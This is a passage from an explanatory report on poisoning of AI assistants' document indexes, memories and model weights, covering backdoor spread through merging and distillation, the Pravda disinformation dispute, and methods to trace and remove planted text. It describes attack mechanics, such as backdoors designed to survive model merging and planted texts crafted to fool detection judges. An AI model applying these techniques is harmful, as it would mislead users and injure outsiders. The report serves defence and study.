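The number of samples needed is a bigger obstacle for the thief. In the earlier example, a page that stayed in the index for 30 days produced 216 corrupted answers. If the developer trained on 1% of the company's conversations, about two of those answers would reach the training set. Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 poisoned samples to make a simple backdoor work reliably in GPT-3.5-turbo. For 50 to reach the training set, the same falsehood would have to affect about 23 such companies, or the developer would have to train on nearly a quarter of this company's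 conversations. The comparison is rough, because a false account number isn't a backdoor and might need more or fewer samples. Contracts with business customers also often forbid training on their conversations, so a false claim spread among ordinary consumers seems more likely to reach the training set.

The closest research concerns agents that turn records of their past work into "skills", written instructions that they reuse. Promptfoo's *Trajectory Poisoning in Self-Evolving Agent Skills*, an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes a study of whether poisoned content in those records ends up in the skills. A skill can last as long as the system that uses it, but it is text stored outside the model, so an administrator can read and delete it.

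No published experiment appears to have followed a falsehood from a planted document, through an assistant's saved answers, into the weights of a newly trained model. No one appears to have measured how many corrupted answers would get through a developer's selection and filtering. If any did, an administrator could not remove them by deleting the original document and the saved note, and their effect would depend on the model's later training.

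## Who is harmed by each kind of attack?

In the supplier example, the employer of the clerk who receives the false account number loses the money, and the supplier, which may never have heard of the assistant, goes unpaid. The clerk loses nothing personally. Either attack can do this damage, but the two differ in how many other people get the same false answer, whether other models inherit it, and whether anyone it affects can remove it.

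### Who gets the false answer

In case A, the thief's page can mislead only people who query one company's index about one supplier, so all 216 corrupted answers in the earlier calculation affect a single firm. But any assistant that searches the web may fetch a poisoned page on the public web, so users of several companies' products could read the same falsehood on the same day.

In one attack covered by the survey by Xu and colleagues, attackers try to reach still more people by searching for a single passage that retrievers will return for unrelated questions on many subjects. Other attacks make the assistant refuse to answer, so its users lose the service. Studies of attacks on whole subjects make up nearly half of the survey's attack studies, but only 2 of its 56 defence studies address such attacks.

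If a thousand companies use the model in case B, all thousand get the false account number in its weights. Most will never ask for that number because they don't deal with the supplier, and some of the others will have a correct page in their own index that the model uses instead. Poisoned weights therefore reach far more systems than the planted page does, but they don't necessarily produce more wrong answers.

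A backdoor harms people only when the trigger is in the input, and the victim may not be the person who put it there. One backdoor tested by Zhang, Rando and colleagues made a model repeat its confidential instructions. A stranger who knew the trigger could type it into a company's chatbot and read those instructions, which would harm the company but not its ordinary users. Another trigger makes poisoned models produce gibberish, and the researchers suggest that a publisher could put it in its own web pages to stop those models from using them. The victims would then be people whose assistants retrieved those pages.

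A poisoning attack without a trigger could affect anyone who asks about the chosen subject. In one study using 50 pairs of products and 50 pairs of facts, poisoned models favored the attacker's side even on questions that were not in the training data. Each user gets only a slightly biased answer, but many users may be affected. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command might reach very few people but harm each of them far more.

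### How poison passes to other models

Many developers start from somebody else's model, so poisoning in one model can spread to others built from it. Agent experiments by Zhan and colleagues showed that a fine-tuned copy, the simplest kind of derived model, can retain a backdoor in a weaker form.

Developers can also merge models, combining the weights of several fine-tuned versions into one model that can do all their tasks. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, tested what happens when one of the versions has a backdoor. Let $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ be the weights of the shared base model and $\Delta\theta_i$ the change that fine-tuning made in version $i$. The merged model is

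$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \mathrm{Merge}(\Delta\theta_1, \Delta\theta_2, \ldots, \Delta\theta_N)$$

If $\mathrm{Merge}$ averages three versions of a model, a backdoor in one of them enters the new model at a third of its original strength, and the other two versions do not reinforce it.

In their main test, Yuan and colleagues merged three versions of Llama-3-8B using four different methods. Every method reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%. Their backdoor, designed to survive merging, still worked 92–100% of the time, even on tasks for which the attacker had no data. On inputs without the trigger, the merged model's accuracy stayed within 3.4 percentage points of an unpoisoned merge, so the person merging the models would probably notice nothing. However, the backdoor behaviour was very simple, since the model only had to output one fixed word.

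That attacker controlled the entire uploaded model. Someone who had only planted web pages would normally have produced an ordinary backdoor, the kind that merging removed. But the formula suggests that merging would not remove poison already in $\theta_{\text{pre}}$, because every version shares it and merging dilutes only the changes made in fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues put the backdoor in one of the merged versions and did not test this case.

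*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack that targets the safety training of merged models. The attacker prepares models that look safe separately but become unsafe when somebody combines them. Testing each downloaded model before merging would therefore miss the problem. The earlier merging attacks relied on a trigger, which defenders can at least look for in the input.

The third route is to train a new model on an older model's answers, which developers do at almost every stage of training. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (Liang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary poison seldom passes on this way. When poisoned models were given questions from standard training sets, less than 0.1% of their answers contained the poison. This is because the second developer chooses the questions, and few of them are about the attacker's subject. Across about 4.3 million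 queries in three datasets, the proportion relevant to the poison never exceeded 0.24%. Poisoning as much as 40% of the first model's training data wouldn't help the attacker, because it doesn't change what the second developer asks.

However, a small percentage may still be enough. One of the datasets has 939,343 queries, so a rate just under 0.1% would allow more than 900 poisoned answers, far more than Souly and colleagues needed to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo. The protection is better against a backdoor triggered by a rare string, since ordinary questions will hardly ever contain it.

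Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. It makes the first model insert the attacker's text into answers on unrelated subjects, and models trained on those answers became about as corrupted as the first. This also makes the attack easier to detect, because testers have many more chances to see the text when it appears in unrelated answers.

### People who never use the system

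Besides the unpaid supplier, an attack can harm other outsiders, including rival businesses and politicians. In every comparison used by Zhang, Rando and colleagues, the model learned to prefer one product and rate a rival lower, such as Epson's printers when the poison favoured HP's. The businesses that Microsoft caught planting memories in assistants sought the same advantage over their competitors. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* reports that several chatbots confirmed an invented story that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had tried to sell gold from a mine to Turkish companies at a discount. Lawfare describes similar false corruption stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that named a hotel and a villa.

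Users can see the AI system's answer and may check it, but outsiders harmed by the answer never see it and may notice nothing wrong until a payment goes missing or orders fall.

Some evidence suggests that a model's weights can hold the kind of detail the thief needs. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, had memorised text. According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), the model reliably reproduced a company's phone number and web address from a press release when given the company's name. A forged number could presumably enter the weights in the same way. The tested model had no post-training, so a finished assistant might not repeat the number as readily.

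### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed it in February 2024. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that the network published about 3.6 million articles on 150 domains in 2024, and that most pages on those domains drew fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. Because so few people read it, the network looked to many researchers like an attempt to influence AI systems, which they call "LLM grooming".

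NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published the best-known test in March 2025. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard asked each chatbot about 15 false stories in three ways: as a neutral question, a leading question, and a request from someone trying to spread the story. That made 450 answers in all, according to UNITED24 Media, and seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda sites. According to The Decoder, 33.5% of answers repeated the falsehood, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% were inconclusive.

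Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, got much lower figures. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Three of their questions concerned well-known claims that mainstream media had debunked, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and none of the answers cited Pravda. All 34 citations came from narrower questions, with 14 from five questions taken from NewsGuard and 20 from five of their own that closely followed Pravda stories. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda citations would have appeared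 across all kinds of question.

Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard's methods. The company did not publish its full list of prompts or its rules for classifying answers, and some prompts were obscure and designed to get past safety filters. The researchers say NewsGuard also included in its 33% some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. These choices, along with differences in the chatbots and stories tested, probably explain much of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that their own study has limits too, including its small number of questions.

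Their test of the grooming theory is weaker than it looks. The experiments with added correct texts showed that planted documents work best where they have few competitors, so a successful campaign of retrieval poisoning would also produce citations mainly on obscure subjects. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes a tactic in which an attacker may even choose a subject because no reliable source has covered it. Alyukov and colleagues reply that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk, whether or not Western media have covered the subject, and doesn't seem to target gaps. That is a fair argument about the network's intentions, but the user still gets a false answer because the false page was available and no better one was. Riddle likewise argues that the two sets of findings are compatible.

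Neither study can show whether a false answer came from retrieval or from training, because both tested finished chatbots as the public uses them, most or all with web search, and neither compared answers with search on and off. A citation to Pravda shows that the chatbot retrieved the page, but a missing citation doesn't show that the chatbot learned the falsehood in training. In the academic study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim and never cited Pravda. It might have learned the claims in training, found them on other sites, or agreed with the question.

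Press coverage added to the confusion. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data," though they also mentioned web crawlers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presented their report as a finding about training data.

Retrieval is the more likely cause in 2025, given the dates. DFRLab searched the Common Crawl archive, a major source of training data, and found only 37 pages from Pravda's English-language site in November 2024. The chatbots that NewsGuard tested a few months later must have been trained on text collected even earlier. Training could still be a cause, because developers also run their own crawlers and the same stories appeared on other sites.

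It may become a more important one. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab says this will almost certainly skew future models, but its own tests had mixed results. The Llama model reproduced one article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word, and the archive had at least 17 copies of it from 2023. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before Pravda published most of its articles, so DFRLab couldn't run the same test on those.

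The Institute of the Estonian Language tested 60 models with web search turned off, to isolate what they had learned, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*. It asked 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Anthropic's Claude models did best, and Mistral's came in the bottom third. Another Claude model graded the answers, but disinformation experts checked its grading. A low score shows that a model accepts propaganda without having retrieved it. It doesn't show who put the propaganda in the training data or whether they meant to poison anything.

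The opposite approach is to leave search on and block the suspect sites. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, used questions on subjects that mainstream media hadn't covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large gave 128 answers each, and repeated the contested claim in 70% and 71% of them. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral in 48% (about 34% of all its answers).

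GDI then gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. The list cut the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim didn't clearly change (10 of 34 against 13). The sample is too small to prove that blocking fails. If the result holds up, other sites may have been repeating the claims, or the model may have been inclined to agree regardless of what it found. Some of the claims were too recent for the model to have learned them in training, including one about the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village, which Russian state media had announced only weeks before.

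The cause determines which remedy can work. If a chatbot retrieves Pravda pages, its operator can block them immediately, and a reliable article on the subject would help every chatbot that searches the web. If the claims are in the model's weights, blocking the sites removes the citations but may not change the answers. Users would then no longer see the source that might have made them suspicious.

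Users of less common languages seem to be at greater risk from either kind of attack. Pplware reports that France 24 journalists asked Copilot whether a Danish student had died in an attack on a flight school in Ukraine. Copilot correctly rejected the rumour in English and French, but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. Danes were the people most likely to care about the story, and those who asked in Danish could have got the wrong answer.

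### Who can do something about it

The people harmed by an attack are often not the ones who can stop it, and the gap is wider for poisoned weights:

| Where the falsehood is | Who can remove it | What an affected user can do |
|---|---|---|
| A company's private index | The company's administrator | Report the answer to the administrator |
| A public web page | The site's owner, or each assistant's operator by blocking the page | Check the source, if the assistant cites one |
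| An assistant's memory of one user | That user, if the product shows its notes | Delete the note |
| The weights of a model run by its developer | The developer | Switch models, or supply a correct document |
| The weights of a downloaded model | Whoever runs that copy, with enough skill and computing power | Ask whoever runs it, or switch |

In case A, the victim and the person who can delete the page belong to the same company, so it has a strong reason to delete it. In case B, the company rents a model whose weights it can't change and whose training data it has never seen. Ordinary training on clean data weakened or removed many backdoors in the experiments described earlier, so DFRLab goes beyond the evidence when it says that only a full retrain can remove poison from a model's weights. But a customer who rents the model can't do either kind of training. Companies that have downloaded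 the weights can train their own copies further, but neither they nor the developer can repair copies held by others. Withdrawing the model doesn't repair those copies either.

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed text from domains under EU sanctions before training, and they count the Pravda network among these. This protects everyone who later uses the model or builds on it, even if they don't know about the problem. However, it works only for sites that somebody has already identified, and the network's claims can still arrive through other sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources and in the notes X users attach to misleading posts.

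An operator who doesn't know the cause can still filter the answers. NewsGuard's *Two data filters appear able to protect LLMs from Russian infection* reports that adding two of the company's datasets to commercial models as guardrails "completely eliminated" false claims from their answers to a set of test prompts. The ten leading chatbots had given disinformation in one of every five answers to the same prompts. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this result. The prompts also concerned known Russian claims, so the test gives little evidence that the filters would catch a falsehood nobody has catalogued, such as a supplier's forged account number.

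The supplier has the least power of anyone, because it would have to persuade the clerk's employer or the model's developer to look for a fault in a product the supplier doesn't use. It might also struggle to demonstrate the fault. When GDI asked Mistral the same question about the Ukrainian village eight times, the answers ranged from rejecting the claim to stating it as fact.

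## How can the source of the corruption be found?

Suppose the supplier complains, and the clerk's employer accepts that its assistant gave out a false account number. Deleting a page, deleting a saved note or repairing the model's weights will help only if the false number is stored there. The wrong remedy can also seem to work for a while, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

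### Asking the same question again

The easiest test is to ask the clerk's question again with retrieval switched off. If the assistant still gives the thief's number, it can produce that number without the index. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tried this on 100 wrong answers from each of their datasets, none of them caused by an attacker. The test correctly traced 97% of these answers to the model instead of the document store.

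That figure comes from systems without any planted text, so it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly clear a poisoned index. This could happen if the model had learned the same falsehood in training, perhaps because the attacker had spread it across the web. The model would then still give the false answer without retrieval, and an administrator who stopped investigating there would leave the planted page in place. A false answer that persists without retrieval also doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the training data, since models make mistakes without being poisoned.

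Saved memories need a separate check, because switching off retrieval from the index may leave them active. In the simplest cases, with only one source of corruption, the false answer should behave as follows:

| Where the false answer comes from | Retrieval off | Memory off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planted document | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |
| A saved note | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
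| A falsehood in the weights | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| A backdoor in the weights, with its trigger in a retrieved passage | Disappears | Remains | Disappears |

A planted document and a backdoor triggered by a passage give the same results. In the backdoor case, the passage could be the supplier's genuine page, which happens to mention an overdue payment. Reading the passage may show which it is, since a genuine page won't contain the thief's number. The administrator can also give the same question and passages to an unrelated model. A planted falsehood would probably mislead that model too, while a trigger should have no effect on it. The check is imperfect because models differ in how readily they follow false passages.

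A narrower test removes one suspect passage and leaves the rest. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, blank out the passage in the exact input that the model received and run the model again. If the false answer disappears, the passage was needed for it. They point out that changing a stored passage can change what the retriever fetches, so if the passage were deleted from the index instead, the false answer might disappear because a better passage took its place.

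If the false answer remains, the passage may still be poisoned. Suppose the thief planted two pages with the same account number, and either is enough to mislead the model. Blanking out one page at a time doesn't change the answer, so the test would miss both. The administrator has to blank them out together. Zhang, Xin and colleagues also describe an attack that works only when the model sees two planted texts at once. Removing either text stops the false answer but leaves the other in the store.

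Random variation is another source of error. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ on each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all avoid it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.8$, a single run will avoid the false number 20% of the time even if the administrator has blanked out an irrelevant passage. Five such runs in a row would happen by chance only about 0.03% of the time. With $p = 0.25$, ten in a row would still happen by chance about 6% of the time, so an attack that succeeds only occasionally takes many more runs to trace.

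### Tracing a wrong answer to its documents

A document store may hold millions of passages, but the retriever fetches only five or ten for each answer. An operator who logged those passages can check them first. Cui and Liu recommend recording the ranked list of passages, the passages included in the model's input, the complete input and the answer. Without this record, the operator has to repeat the search on an index that may have changed since the user asked the question.

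Cui and Liu's program, RAGCharacter, uses the log to find the words within a passage that are responsible for a false answer. It first blanks out the wording that matches the answer. If that isn't enough, it tests up to five passages, then up to five sentences in the most influential passage, and then up to twelve phrases. It then repeatedly halves the best candidate to find shorter text whose removal still stops the false answer. In their example, an assistant says that Sydney is Australia's capital, although one of its three passages correctly names Canberra. The program traces the error to a sentence in another passage.

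By default, RAGCharacter investigates an answer only if its wording appears in one of the passages, so it would skip a case where a passage contained a backdoor's trigger but not the false answer. Cui and Liu deliberately exclude corrupted weights from their study.

The log can also miss a planted text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues note that such a text may rank just below the passages the model saw and can move up once the administrator deletes the texts above it. Two tracing methods therefore search further down the ranking.

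*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, which starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It fetches the top five passages and asks a language model whether each one pushes the reader towards that answer, whether or not the answer is true. It sets aside the passages that do, fetches replacements, and repeats the check until it has five passages that don't.

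Because the judge doesn't check whether a page is true, RAGForensics can't distinguish a forged page from one that contains an honest mistake. It could also flag a correct page if someone reported a correct answer as wrong. Zhang, Xin and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own method, since an attacker could file false reports to get genuine documents removed. For example, the thief might report the supplier's real account number as wrong. The researchers recommend that a person check the result.

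The judge also has to read the planted text, so an attacker can try to mislead it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested planted texts that included either a sentence saying the text would lead to the correct answer or the correct answer itself. RAGForensics still classified more than 96% of the texts correctly.

RAGForensics did much worse when Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested it on four attacks that make a system refuse to answer. It missed 54–87% of the planted texts in two question collections. They attribute the misses to hostile instructions in those texts, which misled the judge. After they removed everything RAGForensics had flagged, one of the attacks still worked at least 69% of the time.

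Their own method, RAGOrigin, relies less on a single judgement. It ranks the stored texts by similarity to the question and tests them in that order, five at a time. It gives each batch to the model with the question and checks whether the reported wrong answer comes back. The search stops when half of the batches tried so far have failed to produce that answer. If five planted texts fill the first batch and the second batch is clean, the search ends after ten texts. If 50 planted texts fill the first ten batches, it continues through ten clean ones and covers 100 texts.

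RAGOrigin then computes three numbers for each text $u$ in this set. $\mathrm{ES}(u)$ is the similarity between the text's embedding and the question's. $\mathrm{SC}(u)$ measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, and $\mathrm{GC}(u)$ how well it can predict the wrong answer after reading the text and the question. RAGOrigin puts the three on a common scale, shown by the bars, and averages them:

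$$\mathrm{RS}(u) = \frac{\overline{\mathrm{ES}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{SC}}(u) + \overline{\mathrm{GC}}(u)}{3}$$

A clustering program divides the texts into two groups by this score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned. The program always makes two groups, even when no texts are planted, so RAGOrigin can flag clean texts when the fault is in the model. That makes it important to run the retrieval-off test first. The forced split probably also explains why a version that examined only the top five texts missed up to 80% of the poison in one attack, since the clustering puts some of the five in the clean group even if all of them are planted.

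Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested RAGOrigin against attackers who knew exactly how it worked. They altered the planted texts by adding honest text, text aimed at another question, or strings of characters optimised to lower the second and third scores. RAGOrigin still classified at least 97% of texts correctly on Natural Questions. The researchers did not try to lower the similarity score, because a text that resembles the question less is less likely to be retrieved. The features that expose a planted text are largely the ones that make it work, so removing them would weaken the attack.

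These results are encouraging, but the same team designed both the method and the attacks meant to defeat it, and the main tests planted five texts per question. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) warns that tracing can be less accurate when the attacker paraphrases the poisoned text or when clean and malicious documents both contribute to the answer.

Finding the source need not take much time or money. On a machine with eight graphics processors, RAGOrigin took about two seconds per incident, close to the time the system needed to answer a question. Using a commercial model cost less than a tenth of a cent. RAGOrigin remained accurate when the researchers enlarged the store to 16.7 million texts.

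### Reading the model's internal activity

RAGForensics and RAGOrigin start only after somebody has noticed a wrong answer. Two other methods use the model's internal calculations to flag a suspect answer before anyone relies on it. These two need direct access to the model, so a company that rents one through an online service can't run them.

In June 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, described TRACE. It measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the chance that the model will begin its reply with a set phrase, "Yes, the answer is:". If $x_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$, $x$ is the whole input and $y$ is the set phrase, then

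$$\mathrm{Influence}(x_i) = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_i} \log P(y \mid x) \big\rVert_2$$

A high value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the phrase. TRACE picks out the five most influential tokens in each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question. If the same word or phrase is influential in several passages, TRACE treats it as a suspect. TRACE then repeats the calculation with the suspect phrase as $y$, and raises an alarm if influential tokens again recur across the passages.

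The alarm applies to the whole set of retrieved passages and doesn't identify which ones were planted. But the recurring phrase often contains the attacker's answer, so an administrator could search the store for that phrase. Chen and colleagues compared TRACE with RAGForensics on three models, and TRACE was faster and detected at least as many attacks in every test. However, they used TRACE's most sensitive setting and did not compare false alarms.

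Honest sources also repeat one another. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of clean passages in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of its tests on these sets, compared with 13% on ordinary clean passages. A single planted document, by contrast, leaves no repetition to detect. Chen and colleagues say TRACE isn't validated for such attacks, so CorruptRAG's single texts might well escape it.

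*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes its input, to detect false answers based on planted passages. The method records activations from every layer at the last token of the input, just before the model begins its answer. It does this for correct answers based on accurate passages and for false answers based on planted ones. A second neural network learns to group recordings of the same kind together. The method then compares a new answer's recording with 100 reference recordings and gives the answer the label of the most similar one.

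Unlike TRACE, RevPRAG remained accurate when only one of the five retrieved passages was planted. But it labels only the answer, so someone still has to find the planted passage. Its training data contrasts successful attacks with correct answers, so some of its accuracy could come from detecting wrong answers in general, or the style of the planted texts. The attackers in its main experiments did not try to evade it.

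The main results for the four methods, from their developers' own tests, are:

| Method | What it flags | Poison detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | Individual passages | 97–100% | 0–3% |
| RAGOrigin | Individual passages | 99–100% | 0–3% |
| TRACE, balanced setting | The set of retrieved passages | 88% | 13% |
| RevPRAG | The answer | 97–99.9% | 0.1–7% |

The false alarm rates matter more for TRACE and RevPRAG because these methods screen every answer. The assistant from the earlier calculation answers 2,000 questions a day and retrieves the thief's page for nine of them. If the thief planted enough copies for TRACE to detect the repetition, TRACE at its balanced setting would raise about 8 genuine alarms and 262 false ones a day. RevPRAG, with a false alarm rate of 1%, would raise about 20 false alarms a day, when only about seven answers were actually corrupted.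 Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE only as a first screen, with a further check on whatever it flags.

### Tracing behaviour to training samples

If the system still gives the false number with retrieval and memory off, and the number isn't in the operator's standing instructions, it probably comes from the weights. Any document in the training data could then be responsible, so there is no short list of passages to examine.

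Influence functions are a way to estimate which ones were. They ask how the model would have changed if one training sample $z$ had counted slightly more, by an amount $\varepsilon$. As in the earlier formula for poisoned pretraining, the weights would shift by about $-\varepsilon H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z)$, with the same curvature matrix $H$. Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on the bad output, $z_{\text{bad}}$, gives the approximate change in that loss:

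$$\Delta L(z_{\text{bad}}) \approx -\varepsilon\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z_{\text{bad}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta; z)$$

A strongly negative result means that giving the sample more weight would make the bad output more likely, so the sample probably helped cause it. An investigator can calculate this result for every training sample and rank the samples by it.

In practice, the plain ranking often fails. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Δ-Influence* that a leading version identified only a few of the poisoned samples in image classifiers and wrongly flagged many clean ones. Their method measures how each sample's influence changes when they pair the misclassified picture with a random label and blur, rotate or recolour it. This breaks the link between the picture and the poison, so the influence of the poisoned samples drops sharply, while that of most clean samples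 changes little. They repeat this with several alterations and flag only the samples whose influence drops in nearly all of them.

The method can flag poisoned training samples using just one misclassified picture and no knowledge of the attack. Li and colleagues tested it on classifiers trained on 50,000 pictures, of which attackers had altered between 125 and 500. Across three kinds of attack, removing the influence of the samples it flagged worked better than removing the influence of those flagged by five other detection methods. Missed samples matter because a model retrained after only half the poison is removed can still have the backdoor.

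The search is far larger for language models. If documents were the same length as those in the Anthropic study, 11 trillion tokens of training data would contain about 6.5 billion of them, and 250 poisoned documents would be one in 26 million. Computing a gradient for every document would take roughly as much computation as training the model, since training consists mainly of computing those gradients. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ would have 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it. The blurring and rotating would also need an equivalent for text. Good results on 50,000 pictures are therefore weak evidence that influence functions could find the thief's invoices.

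An investigator who has the training data and knows the false account number can search for it. This takes much less work, but it works best for exact text, and an investigator looking for a backdoor must first know what to search for. The clerk's employer probably can't search because it has never had the developer's training data. In case A, by contrast, the employer's own administrator could start with five logged passages.

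### Looking for a backdoor that nobody has triggered

Influence functions need an example of the bad behaviour, and a backdoor may not have produced one yet. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the backdoor either, since Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones.

The US intelligence programme TrojAI, which began work in 2020, tried to detect backdoors in finished models without relying on their training data. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches.

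Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when investigators had reference models for comparison. On large, complex models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

Trigger inversion works backwards from possible bad behaviour to the trigger that would cause it. For an image classifier with ten categories, a program can take each category in turn and look for a small patch that makes the classifier put many different pictures in it. If a very small patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the test models grew larger, but it takes a lot of computing power.

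Triggers are much harder to find in a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible triggers of just three tokens, and the attacker could have chosen almost any output. A program can use gradients to avoid trying every combination, but it still needs some idea of the behaviour it is looking for. The trigger may not even be a fixed string, since Reese and colleagues mention abstract concepts and the context of a conversation as possibilities. According to the final report, large language models are an unsolved problem, and their scale and subtler triggers make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

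A search for backdoors in a model may find a weakness that no attacker planted. TrojAI researchers found that models develop "natural trojans", which are false shortcuts learned from ordinary data. For example, a classifier trained on pictures in which cows nearly always stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. An attacker can exploit this weakness much like a planted backdoor, so a company has reason to fix it whether or not someone planted it. But an investigator who then searches the training data for poisoned samples may find none because there were never any.

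## Is deleting the planted document enough?

Deleting the planted document is enough if its claim isn't stored anywhere else, because the document never changed the model's weights. New answers about the supplier then draw on the remaining pages.

*MemPoison* tested deletion on agents' saved notes, which a system looks up much like documents. The researchers deleted the notes they had planted, let other notes take their places in the search results, and asked the same questions again. Of the corrupted answers, 96.4% became correct when the poison was a single note, 90.5% when the attack needed several notes together, and 93.1% when the note mattered only in a particular context.

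The *MemPoison* researchers already knew which notes to delete. For document stores, Zhang, Xin and colleagues used RAGOrigin to find the planted texts. Deleting the texts it flagged reduced the attack's success rate to zero in most of their tests.

There is little research on cleaning up after an attack. In their survey, Xu and colleagues count 42 studies of attacks mainly on the document store, but only 4 of defences that mainly protect its integrity, record where its contents came from or repair it. Nobody appears to have measured how often deleted poison comes back in working systems.

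### What can survive the deletion

In case A, the thief's notice is stored both as a file in the shared folder and as passages in the index. If the administrator deletes only the file, the passages stay retrievable unless the indexing software checks for missing files. If they delete only the passages, the next overnight indexing run adds them again. A crawler can also re-add deleted passages from a public web page, and blocking one address doesn't stop it from collecting a copy at another.

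The thief may also have planted several versions of the notice in different words. Deleting four out of five may achieve very little, because the CorruptRAG tests showed that one remaining version can be enough to corrupt the answer. The fifth may have ranked too low to appear in the log of the clerk's question. But every version has to give the thief's account number, so searching the whole store for that number should find most of them.

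Sometimes the false text is one altered line in a page that the company needs. Cui and Liu point out that most tracing methods identify whole passages, so operators either remove too much or leave some of the poison behind. Correcting the line and reindexing the page avoids both problems.

Deleting an entry from the index may not erase it from the disk. Many vector databases, which store and search embeddings, use an HNSW graph that links each embedding to its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links, and removing an embedding would break some of them, so the software usually marks the entry as deleted and skips it in search results.

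Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, put 5,000 Wikipedia texts into each of three such systems and tried to delete 500:

- ChromaDB stopped returning the deleted entries to normal queries, but all 500 embeddings were still in its index file.
- Weaviate also stopped returning them, but its files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes, which suggests that it had recorded the deletions without removing the data.
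- The type of FAISS index they tested doesn't support deletion, so an operator would have to rebuild it without the planted page or filter the page out of every result.

For ChromaDB and Weaviate, this is mainly a privacy problem, because someone who copies the files may be able to partly reconstruct deleted text. A deleted notice can't mislead a clerk if no query returns it. But restoring a backup made before the deletion makes the notice retrievable again.

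A delete command can also fail silently. *memorywire* (2026) describes a common interface to several memory systems. One of them, Cognee, doesn't return its own record identifiers when it saves something, so the interface creates substitutes. A command to delete a record by its substitute identifier does nothing. An administrator should therefore search for the record after running the command.

The false number can also persist in saved answers. To save money, many operators use a semantic cache, which stores earlier answers and returns them without running the model when a new question is close enough in meaning to an old one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) lists Amazon's, Microsoft's and Alibaba's cloud platforms among those that offer one. The study is about attackers who fill the cache with their own questions, but a false answer that came from a planted page would persist in the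 same way. Deleting the page wouldn't change the saved answer, because the system returns it without consulting the page.

*FinCacheServe* (2026) reduces this risk by linking each saved answer to the evidence and document versions behind it, so the system stops reusing the answer when one of those documents changes. An operator without such links has to clear the whole cache, or at least every answer that contains the false number.

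### Notes that came from other notes

Deleting a saved note leaves behind anything the assistant has since made from it, such as a weekly summary or a payment plan.

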